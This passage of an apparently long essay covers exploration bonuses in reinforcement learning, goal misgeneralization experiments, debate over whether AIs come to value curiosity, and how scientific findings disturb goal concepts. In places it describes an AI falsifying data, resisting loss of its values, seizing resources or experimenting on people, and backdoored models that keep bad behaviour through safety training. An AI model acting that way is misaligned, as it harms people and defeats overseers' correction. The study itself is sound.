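*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the method so that designers can take back each bonus after any delay. It tests three delays in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 point. The bonus is α/n, where n counts the visits to a position within the episode. If this bonus is never taken back, the agent can earn more by delaying the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, each step of delay reduces the goal's value by at most 0.005 points. With α = 0.025, another step on a tile the agent has already visited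 n times earns 0.025/(n + 1), which is more than 0.005 until n reaches 4. The agent therefore earns more by standing still for about three extra steps on each new tile.

The results for those settings show both the dawdling and the effect of the delay. An episode ended after 640 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. Some versions subtracted a running average from the bonus, so a typical step earned about zero.

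| Reward | Average subtracted? | Training steps until the agent reached the goal reliably | Average steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | – | never | – |
| Plain bonus | no | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | yes | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Taken back at the end | no | never | – |
| Taken back 10 steps later | yes | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Taken back 10 steps later | no | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
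| Taken back 1 step later | yes | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| Taken back 1 step later | no | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

The agent with the plain bonus learned the task, but it took about 25 more steps to reach the goal than the agents that lost each bonus soon after receiving it. One version with the same theoretical guarantee never learned to reach the goal. A large loss on the last step can teach an agent that states near the end of an episode, including the goal, are bad. The theorem implies that the agent would eventually unlearn this, but it had not done so after 10 million training steps.

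The problem gets much worse in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, taking back one point after 1,000 steps requires subtracting 1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000 points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues found that agents that lost their bonuses at the end of the episode never earned any task reward. Taking each bonus back one step later worked better, but those agents still scored significantly lower than agents with a plain bonus.

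This failure is easy to detect because the agent's task score stays at or near zero. It is also fairly safe with respect to the agent's goals, since the agent is incompetent rather than pursuing novelty. It still gives designers a reason to return to the plain bonus, which scores higher but has no guarantee.

### Correcting the bonus only where it misleads

The 2025 paper proposes a way to keep more of the bonus. The agent learns separate estimates of the task reward and the bonus it can expect from each action. The method adjusts the bonus only when it would change whether an action looks worse than the current policy. If the action is worse for the task but the bonus makes it look at least as good overall, the method lowers the bonus just enough that the action looks worse again. If the action is at least as good for the task but the bonus makes it look worse, the method raises the bonus.

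Suppose the mouse agent currently runs the dose-finding study, which earns 5 points for the task and 1 for surprise. The whisker experiment would earn 1 point for the task and 7 for surprise. If nothing else depends on the choice, the method cuts the whisker experiment's surprise bonus from 7 to just under 5. That brings its total to just under 6, so the agent stays with the dose-finding study. The whisker experiment still keeps most of its bonus, whereas potential-based shaping would have to cancel all of it.

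In *Montezuma's Revenge*, every version of this method beat the decaying bonus and the versions that take the bonus back. A version that phases the correction in during training also beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038). The evidence comes from only one game, though it is a hard one where the earlier methods had failed. The decaying bonus, the plain bonus and each version of this method had 20 runs each, but the versions that take the bonus back had only 10 runs or one.

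The proof assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate. Early in training they are not, so the researchers phased the correction in. An agent that wrongly expects an untested drug to do badly would lose part of the bonus for testing it, and might never find out that it was wrong. An evaluator could look for rarely tried actions whose bonus the method keeps cutting.

### Making the task a constraint

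Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, let the agent pursue the bonus only as far as its task return doesn't suffer. Their method trains two policies. One maximizes a mixture of task reward and bonus, and the other maximizes the task reward alone and provides a standard of comparison. In effect, the method scores the mixed policy on

task return + bonus return + α × (its task return − the task-only policy's task return)

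where α is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts as training goes on. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and the method updates each with what the other collects.

If the task-only policy runs the dose-finding study, its task return is 5. A mixed policy that runs the whisker experiment scores 1 + 7 + α(1 − 5) = 8 − 4α, and a mixed policy that runs the dose-finding study scores 5 + 1 + 0 = 6. The whisker experiment scores higher when α is below 0.5. Setting α to 0.5 has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 2/3, so the method in effect tunes the bonus weight automatically.

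Caron and colleagues point out that adding a weighted exploration bonus is one way to maximize the task reward subject to a minimum amount of exploration. That constraint protects exploration rather than the task. Chen and colleagues instead required that the task return not fall.

The method depends on how good the task-only policy is. At the start of training, that policy may earn nothing, so the constraint has no effect and the agent explores freely, as designers would want. But if the task-only policy settles on a mediocre drug, the constraint only stops the mixed policy from doing worse than that drug. Forbes and colleagues add that there is no proof that the method leaves the best policies unchanged, and that it needs extra networks and settings. If the method failed, the mixed policy's task return would stay below the task-only policy's for long stretches.

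### One policy for exploring and another for the task

Designers can keep the task reward separate from the exploration bonus. In *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019) trained one policy on each. They divided each episode into up to eight parts, and a scheduler randomly picked which policy controlled the agent in each part. Both policies learned from all of the agent's experience, so if the exploration policy happened to find a large task reward, the task policy could learn how to get it.

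One experiment used a 3D maze with two corridors. One corridor had apples worth 0.05 points each near the start, and the other had a single reward worth 1 point at the far end. Only the agent with two policies learned to reach the large reward in all three runs. Agents trained on the sum of the bonus and the task reward often settled for the apples. The apples were a distraction within the task reward itself, and the exploring policy helped because it could ignore them for a while.

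Separate policies did not always help. In a harder maze, where each room's exit was at the point of a V-shaped wall, an agent that added a prediction-error bonus to its task reward succeeded in one of three runs. An agent with the same bonus but two policies succeeded in none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task policy had not yet found a reward to learn from, so the agent spent half its time moving at random. With only three runs each, the difference could easily be chance. An agent with two policies and a different bonus succeeded in all three runs. That bonus rewards reaching places, such as doorways, where the agent's likely future changes sharply.

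No theorem supports this method, but the task policy's reward never includes the bonus, and designers can run that policy alone after training. The agent in these experiments was also much less sensitive to how the rewards were scaled. The separation wasn't complete, because the two policies shared part of a neural network.

The drawback is the time spent under the exploring policy, which is not rewarded for doing the task. That is harmless in a maze, but in a laboratory it uses up mice and money and could be dangerous. Designers can at least limit this time, for example by letting the exploring policy choose only one experiment in ten. They can also record which policy chose each experiment. If the task policy keeps choosing whisker experiments, an exploration bonus in its reward can't be the cause, because its reward doesn't include one.

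### Exploring because the task requires it

An agent can have a good reason to explore even if it is rewarded only for the task. Suppose the mouse agent has time for 10 more studies. A familiar drug earns 5 points per study. A new drug has a 20 percent chance of earning 10 points per study and otherwise earns nothing, and one study is enough to tell which.

If the agent never tests the new drug, it earns 10 × 5 = 50 points. If it tests the new drug first, it can expect 0.2 × 10 = 2 points from that study. In each of the other nine studies, it can use whichever drug is better, for an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points. Its expected total is 2 + 9 × 6 = 56 points.

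The information from the test is worth 9 × (6 − 5) = 9 points over the later studies. The agent loses 5 − 2 = 3 points by running the test instead of studying the familiar drug, so it should run the test for a net gain of 6. With N studies left, testing is worthwhile if 2 + 6(N − 1) is more than 5N, which means N must be greater than 4. An agent with only three studies left should stay with the familiar drug.

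The whisker experiment has value in this calculation only if its result could change which drug the agent chooses, no matter how surprising that result is. This keeps the agent from seeking novelty forever, without any weight to tune. The agent stops exploring when it no longer expects the information to add more task reward than it gives up to get it.

The calculation extends to long sequences of experiments if the designers treat the agent's beliefs as part of its state. Caron and colleagues describe this as a *Bayes-adaptive* decision process, in which each action changes both the world and the agent's beliefs about it. The best policy for the task reward in such a process already includes the right amount of exploration, so an agent that could compute it would need no exploration bonus. Real systems have to approximate this policy, because even 20 untested drugs that each either work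 or don't allow more than a million possible worlds, and the agent would have to plan for how its beliefs about them might change.

The answer also depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If the agent gave the new drug only a 5 percent chance of working, testing it would be worthwhile only with more than 19 studies left. With 10 left, an agent that was wrongly pessimistic would never run the test that would correct its belief. An evaluator would see the agent stay on its task but stop trying new things early, which would lose discoveries but not threaten the goal.

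Many agents skip such calculations and take a random action some of the time, which can be enough. In one test by Forbes and colleagues, an agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. An agent with no bonus, whose share of random moves fell from 100 percent to 10 percent, learned the best route in about 500 episodes. An agent that also received a large bonus from random network distillation took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. When the researchers lengthened the cliff to try to make the bonus necessary, the agent without one still did about as well as any other. Random moves were not enough in DoorKey, where the agent with no bonus never learned to reach the goal in the setting above. So a designer has some reason to try an agent without a bonus before deciding how to make a bonus safe.

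### Bonuses for language models

The choice among these remedies is different for a language model because its reward often comes only once, at the end of a response. Suppose a model earns 1 point for the correct final answer to a mathematics problem, and its designers add a bonus of β/√n for any answer, right or wrong, that it has now given n times. Once the model can solve the problem, repeating the correct answer always earns more than 1 point and a new wrong answer earns β, so the correct answer earns more whenever β is below 1.

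The threshold is much lower on hard problems. If the model's best method is right 10 percent of the time and otherwise produces a familiar wrong answer, it earns about 0.1 points per attempt. An invented answer that is almost certainly wrong earns the bonus β, so the model does better by inventing answers whenever β is above about 0.1. The bonus is therefore most likely to draw the model away from the task on hard problems, where the designers most want it to explore.

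Taking the bonus back at the end of the episode doesn't help here because the bonus also arrives on the final step, so the two would cancel out and the model would receive no bonus. Gradually reducing the bonus's weight or using a separate policy to explore would still work.

Models trained on human preferences pose a more basic problem because their reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a network that learned to predict which responses people prefer and gives each response a single score. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies a reward model that is retrained during training as a replacement for the task reward. The shaping theorems apply only when a bonus is added to the task reward. If the reward model replaces the task reward, a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged would show only that the same policy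 still scores best under the reward model, whose scores may differ from what people wanted.

### What the guarantees cover

Even where the theorems apply, they concern only the optimal policies for a reward, and training may never reach one, as the failed agents in DoorKey and *Montezuma's Revenge* show. The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential, and Bahrpeyma finds that theory offers little direct guidance on how a changing bonus interacts with neural networks and stored experience. For example, an agent that learns from stored experience may keep learning from a bonus it earned when a state was new, long after the state became familiar.

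The theorems also don't establish what goals a trained network will end up with. Taking the bonus back works partly because the agent is slow to learn that the bonus never changes its total reward. Forbes and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the agent keeps exploring in the meantime. But the agent therefore seeks novelty for much of its training, and the learning algorithm strengthens the tendencies that lead it to do so. A network could keep those tendencies after training, even though an optimal policy for its reward never required seeking novelty for its own sake.

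## Whether a trained system comes to want discovery for its own sake

During training, a learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This makes behaviour more likely if it earned a high reward and less likely if it earned a low one. The network doesn't have to represent the reward for this to work, let alone care about it. So the mouse agent could finish training with a tendency to seek surprises, even if its designers had removed the bonus by then.

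Whether such a tendency counts as a goal depends on how it works. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) says that a policy pursues goals if it represents the possible outcomes of its actions and chooses actions by how much it values those outcomes. A policy that links situations directly to actions is just following heuristics. If the mouse agent runs unfamiliar experiments out of habit, the habit may have little effect in a laboratory with different equipment, but if it values discovery, it will look for discoveries wherever it is, including by methods that nobody rewarded in training. Ngo thought most policies in 2022 mainly followed heuristics, and he expected goals to matter more as systems learned to act coherently over longer periods.

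### How a taste for novelty could outlast the bonus

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the mouse agent rates each experiment by the formula

rating = a × usefulness + b × novelty

where usefulness and novelty are each either 0 or 1, and a and b start at zero. After each experiment, the learning algorithm compares the rating with the reward and adjusts a and b to reduce the difference. It adjusts a only if the experiment was useful and b only if it was novel, because otherwise that number had no effect on the rating.

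At first the agent lacks the skill to help any mouse, so all its experiments have a usefulness of 0. The designers give it a bonus of 1 for novelty, and training raises b, its weight on novelty, to 1 while a, its weight on usefulness, stays at 0. The designers then replace the bonus with a reward of 1 for each useful experiment. By now the agent is working on problems where the novel experiments happen to be the useful ones. It rates each of these at 0 + 1 = 1 and receives a reward of 1, so training leaves both weights unchanged. The agent finishes training with a perfect record, although usefulness has no influence on its ratings.

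In the laboratory, the agent gives the dull dose-finding study a rating of 0 and the whisker experiment a rating of 1.

An agent that never received a bonus for novelty would do only somewhat better. If a and b start at zero and the agent trains on the same problems, the algorithm raises both equally until they add up to 1. Each ends at 0.5, so the agent rates the two experiments equally.

Either agent would recover if its later training included enough novel experiments that didn't help any mice. It would rate these above 0 and receive 0, so b would fall, and only a = 1 and b = 0 would fit all the rewards. A real network has billions of weights and may favour one explanation of its rewards over another for reasons that this formula leaves out. But the calculation shows why designers can't assume that a bonus stops mattering once its weight reaches zero. Whether its effect lasts also depends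 on whether later training separates novelty from usefulness.

Ngo suggests that goals learned early in training may remain strong later, and compares this with evolution. Curiosity and territoriality became so deeply ingrained in our animal ancestors that they still motivate people, sometimes in conflict with our more sociable motives. The comparison is loose, since evolution selected genes over many generations while training adjusts a single network.

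### Rewarding discovery without meaning to

Ngo expects AI systems to develop a taste for discovery even if designers never add a bonus for it. He thinks the goals most likely to carry over to new situations are those that training reinforced across many different tasks. Curiosity could be one such goal, as could making money, because both help with so many tasks. He has called these "convergent final goals", since training leads an AI to pursue them for their own sake, although designers would want it to pursue them only as a means to other goals.

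Ngo's early example is a set of agents that DeepMind trained on a wide range of tasks in 2021. They learned generally useful habits, including experimenting and switching to easier targets. Ngo calls these habits heuristics, so the example shows that training can produce experimentation across many tasks but leaves open whether the agents valued experimenting.

People who judge an AI's behaviour can also reward discovery by accident. In a common method, they compare short clips, and a reward model learns from their choices. The method assumes that people judge each clip only by what happens in it. But suppose one clip shows the mouse agent running a blood test that will reveal which drug to try next, and another shows it weighing a healthy mouse for the third time. People will prefer the blood test because of what it makes possible, and the reward model will learn to reward blood tests for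 their own sake.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves an extreme version of this result. If people compare single steps from the same situation, consider the whole expected future, and make enough comparisons to link every situation, the learned reward ranks situations exactly by their future prospects. A situation that is valuable only as a means then gets a high reward of its own. Real comparisons are messier, and with longer clips the learned reward would reflect a mixture of means and ends.

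An agent that comes to value a means even slightly for its own sake can stop pursuing the end. In an example adapted from the same work, each pilot study loses the laboratory 1 point, a finished treatment is worth 20, and the agent has to wait 100 steps for new mice after each treatment. If the agent runs one pilot study, finishes the treatment and waits, it earns (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 points per step. Now suppose the agent has come to value a pilot study at +1 instead of −1. By its own values, repeating this cycle earns (20 + 1)/102, or about 0.21 points per step, while running only pilot studies earns 1 point per step. The agent therefore never finishes a treatment, and the laboratory loses a point at every step.

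The theorem behind this example concerns an agent that perfectly maximizes a misstated reward. The same arithmetic would apply to values that a network learned by itself, if it acted on them consistently. The danger is greatest when the agent can repeat the means without limit but can reach the end only rarely, which is roughly the case with experiments and cures.

### Keys, coins and cheese

Experiments have shown that trained agents can pursue a means after it has stopped being useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and locked chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened but none for picking up keys, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found.

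The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In a maze with 5 chests and 10 keys, for example, the last 5 keys are useless. But the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its rewards and earned it nothing extra. If a reward loses 1 percent of its value per step, a chest opened 30 steps late is worth only about 74 percent as much (0.99³⁰).

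Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: an agent stays capable in new surroundings but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. This experiment is the closest of theirs to the worry about curiosity, because keys, like knowledge, were useful throughout training. But the agent might also have been following a simple rule such as "go to any key you see", without valuing keys in Ngo's sense.

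The best-known example comes from *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

The agent's success rate alone might not have revealed this. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still collected the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent, and the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. An agent that runs through a level will often bump into the coin. Similarly, an agent that only wanted surprises might discover quite a few good drugs, so a laboratory would have to compare its record with that of an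 agent known to ignore the task.

When training rewards two goals equally, the network's own biases determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned to follow colour rather than shape. Nobody could have predicted this from the reward, which fitted both colour and shape. The researchers also found that two parts of their *CoinRun* agent, one choosing actions and the other estimating future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. A network's behaviour may therefore not reflect a single goal.

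Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitutes more readily when they are simpler than the intended goal or occur more often. If they are right, discovery is a plausible substitute for slowing ageing, since nearly every experiment teaches the agent something and very few produce a treatment that works. None of these training experiments isolates curiosity, because the substitutes were places, colours and keys. To isolate it, researchers would have to train matching agents with and without an exploration bonus, remove the bonus, and see which agents still gave up task reward for useless information.

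The evidence from language models is even less direct. A later edition of Ngo's paper cites InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, so training seems to have given it a general disposition to follow instructions. The same edition cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave well in training and badly when the prompt indicated a different date. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. These results make it more believable that a taste for discovery could spread to new tasks and persist, but neither experiment measured curiosity.

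### How often training has to separate the two goals

In *CoinRun*, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20 percent of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. A maze experiment was less encouraging. The agent had to find cheese that always lay somewhere in the upper right, and it kept relying on the cheese's location until the region where the cheese could lie was quite large.

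*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when ordinary training permits this kind of failure. It compares the true goal with a *proxy goal*, such as running to the end of the level. A situation is *distinguishing* if a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can do badly at the true one. Suppose the total reward in each situation lies between 0 and 1, and the trained policy's average reward may fall short of the best possible by up to ε. If the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than ε, training can settle on a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly.

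Such a policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. Suppose novelty is useless in 2 percent of the mouse agent's training problems, and training stops once the agent is within 0.03 of the best possible average. An agent that seeks only novelty loses at most 0.02 on average, so it meets that standard. If it then moves to a laboratory where novelty is useless in 90 percent of problems, and loses more than 0.5 on each of those, its average loss there is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

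The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The *CoinRun* agent improved greatly with 2 percent of its levels randomized, while the maze agent needed much more variety, so no single percentage will be safe for every task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to make distinguishing situations common in training by searching for them. Their method uses *regret*, the difference between the reward the best policy would get in a situation and the reward the agent gets. A second program repeatedly searches for the situations with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the program moves the cheese out of the corner. The researchers prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible also gets within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the situations available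 to the program. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods resisted misgeneralization better than training on a fixed random mixture did, but they didn't always prevent it.

The method requires a reward that can be trusted in the unusual situations, which would be difficult to provide for a scientific agent. Designers would have to know which novel experiments are useless, and often nobody knows that until long afterwards. The method would also fail if the reward still contained a large exploration bonus, because an agent that chased novelty would score well on that reward and so have little regret.

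### Whether an agent needs the drive, and for how long

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in reinforcement learning. He expects designers to write one into the reward function of advanced AI because they will find they need it. He considers this bad for safety, and imagines an AI that could rescue him from a burning house but hesitates because it is also curious about how people behave on fire.

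Byrnes thinks it plausible that designers could switch the drive off once the AI is intelligent enough to seek information for other reasons, as people can when they read an extremely boring book for information they need. He also compares curiosity with protecting the queen in chess. A chess program needs no special drive to keep its queen, because it can learn from experience that losing it usually means losing the game.

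The scores of the *Montezuma's Revenge* agents collapsed as their bonus shrank, which suggests that the bonus shouldn't be switched off too early. This result doesn't refute Byrnes's proposal, because those agents couldn't reason about what they needed to know. A more serious problem is that an agent may stay curious after its designers remove curiosity from the reward. In the calculation with a and b, the agent kept its preference for novelty even though the designers had removed the bonus completely. Byrnes's proposal would therefore need a further stage of training in which the agent often encounters novelty that doesn't help.

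In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares questions whether an AI needs a curiosity drive. He distinguishes curious behaviour, the evolved drive that produces it in people, and curiosity as something people value for its own sake. An effective AI probably has to notice surprises and investigate them until it understands them. Soares argues that this requires only curious behaviour, and that an AI could behave this way without valuing curiosity for its own sake.

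*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI can investigate things by estimating the value of information. One objection is that some discoveries are too unexpected for anyone to estimate their value, as when a curious person digs up an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, then check odd patches of soil whenever doing so took little effort, without enjoying it. They compare adding a love of discovery to such a mind with taking a drug that makes people love opening car doors, which wouldn't help anyone buy groceries and might make them worse at it.

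One comment on Soares's essay objects that a superintelligence may be able to plan its way to curious behaviour, but it first has to become a superintelligence, and a curiosity drive is a very effective way to get there. This is close to Byrnes's position. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede the point in a footnote to the supplement, where they accept that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts and desires about gathering information. In the supplement's main text, they also allow that language models may end up with some means mixed into their terminal goals. So they don't deny that training can have the effect Ngo describes. They are more confident that any resulting drive would look unlike human curiosity, and that a superintelligence would most likely use calculation instead.

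They expect this partly because an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient. Another of their arguments gives a reason to doubt that. They imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and could become an AI that wants happiness. It declines because it predicts that it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would keep that value, because losing it would lead to fewer discoveries. An AI would have a reason to replace its curiosity only if it saw curiosity as a tool. It therefore matters when designers remove the bonus. An AI that can already reason well about information by then may still treat curiosity as a tool, but one that has come to value discovery may resist losing that value.

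Ngo's argument has a weakness too, since it relies on curiosity being useful nearly everywhere. Another commenter on Soares's essay argues that curiosity is useful only if the world contains something new that is worth knowing and the agent lasts long enough to use what it learns. Many copies of an AI that pool their experience may need very little individual curiosity, and an AI that learns from the record of human trial and error may need even less. If so, a language model that learns mainly from existing text is less likely to have come to want discovery for its own sake than Ngo suggests.

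That reply offers little reassurance about the mouse agent, whose job is to find out things that nobody knows. Discovery and reward would almost always coincide in its training, so Ngo's argument is strongest for agents of this kind.

### The proposal for a maximally curious AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed building a maximally curious AI that would try to understand the universe. He argued that it would spare humanity because people make the universe more interesting. On this view, designers should want the AI to value discovery for its own sake.

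The argument that AIs need no curiosity drive doesn't apply to Musk's proposal, because he wants to build one in deliberately. His reasoning is somewhat persuasive. People are complicated, and there may be nothing else like them within reach. An AI that cared about information would therefore have a reason not to destroy them, because it would permanently lose the chance to study them.

Soares replies in a footnote that keeping humans around isn't the most effective or efficient way to satisfy curiosity. For an AI to spare people out of curiosity, it would have to find them more interesting than anything else it could do with the same land, energy and materials. If leaving the Earth to its inhabitants would give the AI 100 discoveries a year, and covering it with laboratories and telescopes would give it 1,000, a maximally curious AI would build the laboratories and telescopes.

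Curiosity might also give the AI a reason to keep some people, but far fewer than there are. The error in an estimated average typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so the error with 10,000 people is 1 percent of the error with one person. The other eight billion would add little to many such estimates. Averages miss much about cultures and individual lives, so the AI might want a larger sample, but it would still have no reason to care how the people in it were treated. It might learn the most by experimenting on them, as in Byrnes's example of the fire.

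An AI that wanted discovery for its own sake would have no obvious point at which to stop. In the forum version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Ngo gives "understand the world" and "having more novel experiences" as examples of goals that an AI could pursue on an ever larger scale. More resources would help with either goal, so the AI would have a reason to take them from people.

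Training for curiosity might also fail to produce it. Ngo gives the example of an AI that is trained to make novel scientific findings but learns to value compelling results, so it falsifies its data. Designers would have to choose a measure of curiosity, and an AI that valued prediction error might be more interested in a screen of static than in any person. Designers who wanted the AI to protect people would do better to make that a goal in its own right, and they would then have to make sure that curiosity didn't outweigh it.

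## What a scientific finding can do to the concepts in a goal

An agent that does not value novelty can still face what de Blanc called an ontological crisis, as the mouse agent does when "ageing" turns out to be several processes. But many findings cause no crisis. Thermostats would have kept working when physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules, whereas an instrument for measuring phlogiston would have lost its purpose when chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist.

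An evaluator can sort findings by how they affect which outcomes count as success under a goal. The evaluator can ask whether familiar outcomes still count as they did before, whether it is clear if unfamiliar outcomes count, and whether the agent can keep acting without choosing an interpretation of the goal.

| What the finding does to the concept | Examples | Old verdicts on known cases | Verdicts on new cases | Can the agent act without choosing? |
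|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains it by finer parts | Temperature, water | Survive | Usually available | Yes |
| Splits it | Jade, Newtonian mass, ageing | Survive where the parts go together | Only where every interpretation agrees | Sometimes |
| Shows that it refers to nothing | Phlogiston, souls | Fail if taken literally | Empty | Not sensibly |
| Turns up cases it never had to settle | Heavy water, tiny paperclips | Survive | Missing | Only if it can avoid the new cases |

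### Concepts explained by finer parts

The easiest findings supply a *bridge law*, a rule that connects a term in the old theory to terms in the new one. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, gives the molecular theory of heat as an example. For an ordinary gas, the law is

average energy of a molecule's motion through space = (3/2)kT

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is a constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping a room at 20 °C, which is 293 kelvins. Once it learns the molecular theory, it could restate the goal as keeping the average energy at about 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A room that was too cold by the old standard is too cold by the new one, and the agent can go on reading its thermometer as before. "Water" survived the discovery of H₂O just as easily, since the lakes and rivers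 that people called water did consist mostly of H₂O.

The agent could still go wrong if it threw the old concept away. The radiation inside a hot oven has a temperature but contains no molecules, so an agent that replaced "temperature" with the formula above couldn't assign it one. Philosophers use the term *multiple realizability* for cases like this, where different things at a lower level can produce the same thing at a higher one. Pärnpuu's main example is pain, which may involve different brain states in a human and a chimpanzee. An agent whose goal is to relieve pain could ignore a chimpanzee in agony if it identified pain with the pattern it had found in human patients. He adds that an agent that knew of only one gene for blue eyes wouldn't notice the problem. So the goal requires the agent to keep the high-level concept and treat each lower-level description as one way of recognizing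 it.

### Concepts that split

For thousands of years, Chinese craftsmen carved a stone that mineralogists now call nephrite. Later they also carved jadeite, much of it from Burma. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that these were two different minerals, but people went on calling both of them jade. By contrast, someone who learned that a yellow lump was iron pyrite did not conclude that there were two kinds of gold. Chemistry alone doesn't explain this difference, which also depends on what people valued in each material. Both minerals had the toughness and beauty that people wanted from jade, whereas pyrite lacked most of what they wanted from gold. An agent told to collect jade would therefore need to know something about why its designers wanted jade in order to decide whether both minerals count.

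Newtonian mass is a harder case because people had built a whole science on it. In relativity, two quantities have a claim to the name. *Rest mass* doesn't depend on an object's speed, while *relativistic mass* is

rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed of the object and c is the speed of light. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion. For a particle at 87 percent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is twice the rest mass. The philosopher Hartry Field took up such cases in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, there may be no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and we should then see it as "partially referring" to both. On this account, a sentence about Newtonian mass is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise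 neither. "A truck has more mass than a bicycle" is true of ordinary trucks and bicycles. "A particle gains mass as it speeds up" is neither true nor false.

Field's account implies that a goal can have a definite meaning in some situations but not in others. Suppose an agent has to maximize the total mass of the particles in a storage ring. Adding particles at the same speed counts as progress whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. But if the agent has to choose between adding particles and speeding up those already there, the old goal doesn't rank the options.

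The same reasoning applies to the mouse agent. Suppose it finds three processes of ageing, of which process A kills the most mice. The table shows how fast each process runs under three treatments, with its speed in untreated mice set to 1.

| Treatment | Process A | Process B | Process C | Average | Fastest process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Drug X | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
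| Drug Y | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 1.0 |

If slowing ageing means slowing the deadliest process, drug X is best. If it means lowering the average rate, drug Y is best, and if it means slowing whichever process is fastest, the diet is best. Only the diet slows ageing on all three interpretations, so "the diet slows ageing" is true by Field's standard. The agent can therefore prefer the diet to no treatment without deciding what ageing is, but it can't prefer the diet to the drugs on the same basis. If it avoided the drugs because the interpretations disagree about whether they slow ageing, it would give up drug X, which slows the deadliest process most.

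Sometimes no interpretation looks right. A blog post, *Ontological Crises* (2018), describes an imaginary AI whose programmer thought in Newtonian terms and told it that only people who exist now matter morally. In relativity, observers moving at different velocities disagree about which distant events are happening now. The disagreement in years is roughly the distance in light years times their relative speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Suppose people have settled the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. If two copies of the AI had speeds towards Andromeda that differed by 30 kilometres per second (one ten-thousandth of the speed of light), their dates for "now" there would be about 250 years apart, so they would disagree about which Andromedans exist now.

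The post lists six ways the AI might resolve this. For example, it could use its own motion as the standard, adopt an official standard of rest, or count only people born early enough for light from their birth to have reached it. It could also abandon the view and guess what the programmer would have chosen instead. The post's author finds all six somewhat counterintuitive. Using the AI's own motion seems closest to the programmer's words, but distant people would then gain and lose moral importance as the Earth turned.

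### Concepts that refer to nothing

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that things released a substance called phlogiston when they burned, and that a candle in a closed jar went out when the air could hold no more phlogiston. Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned brightly and mice survived longer than in ordinary air, and he called it "dephlogisticated air". Antoine Lavoisier understood this gas to be oxygen.

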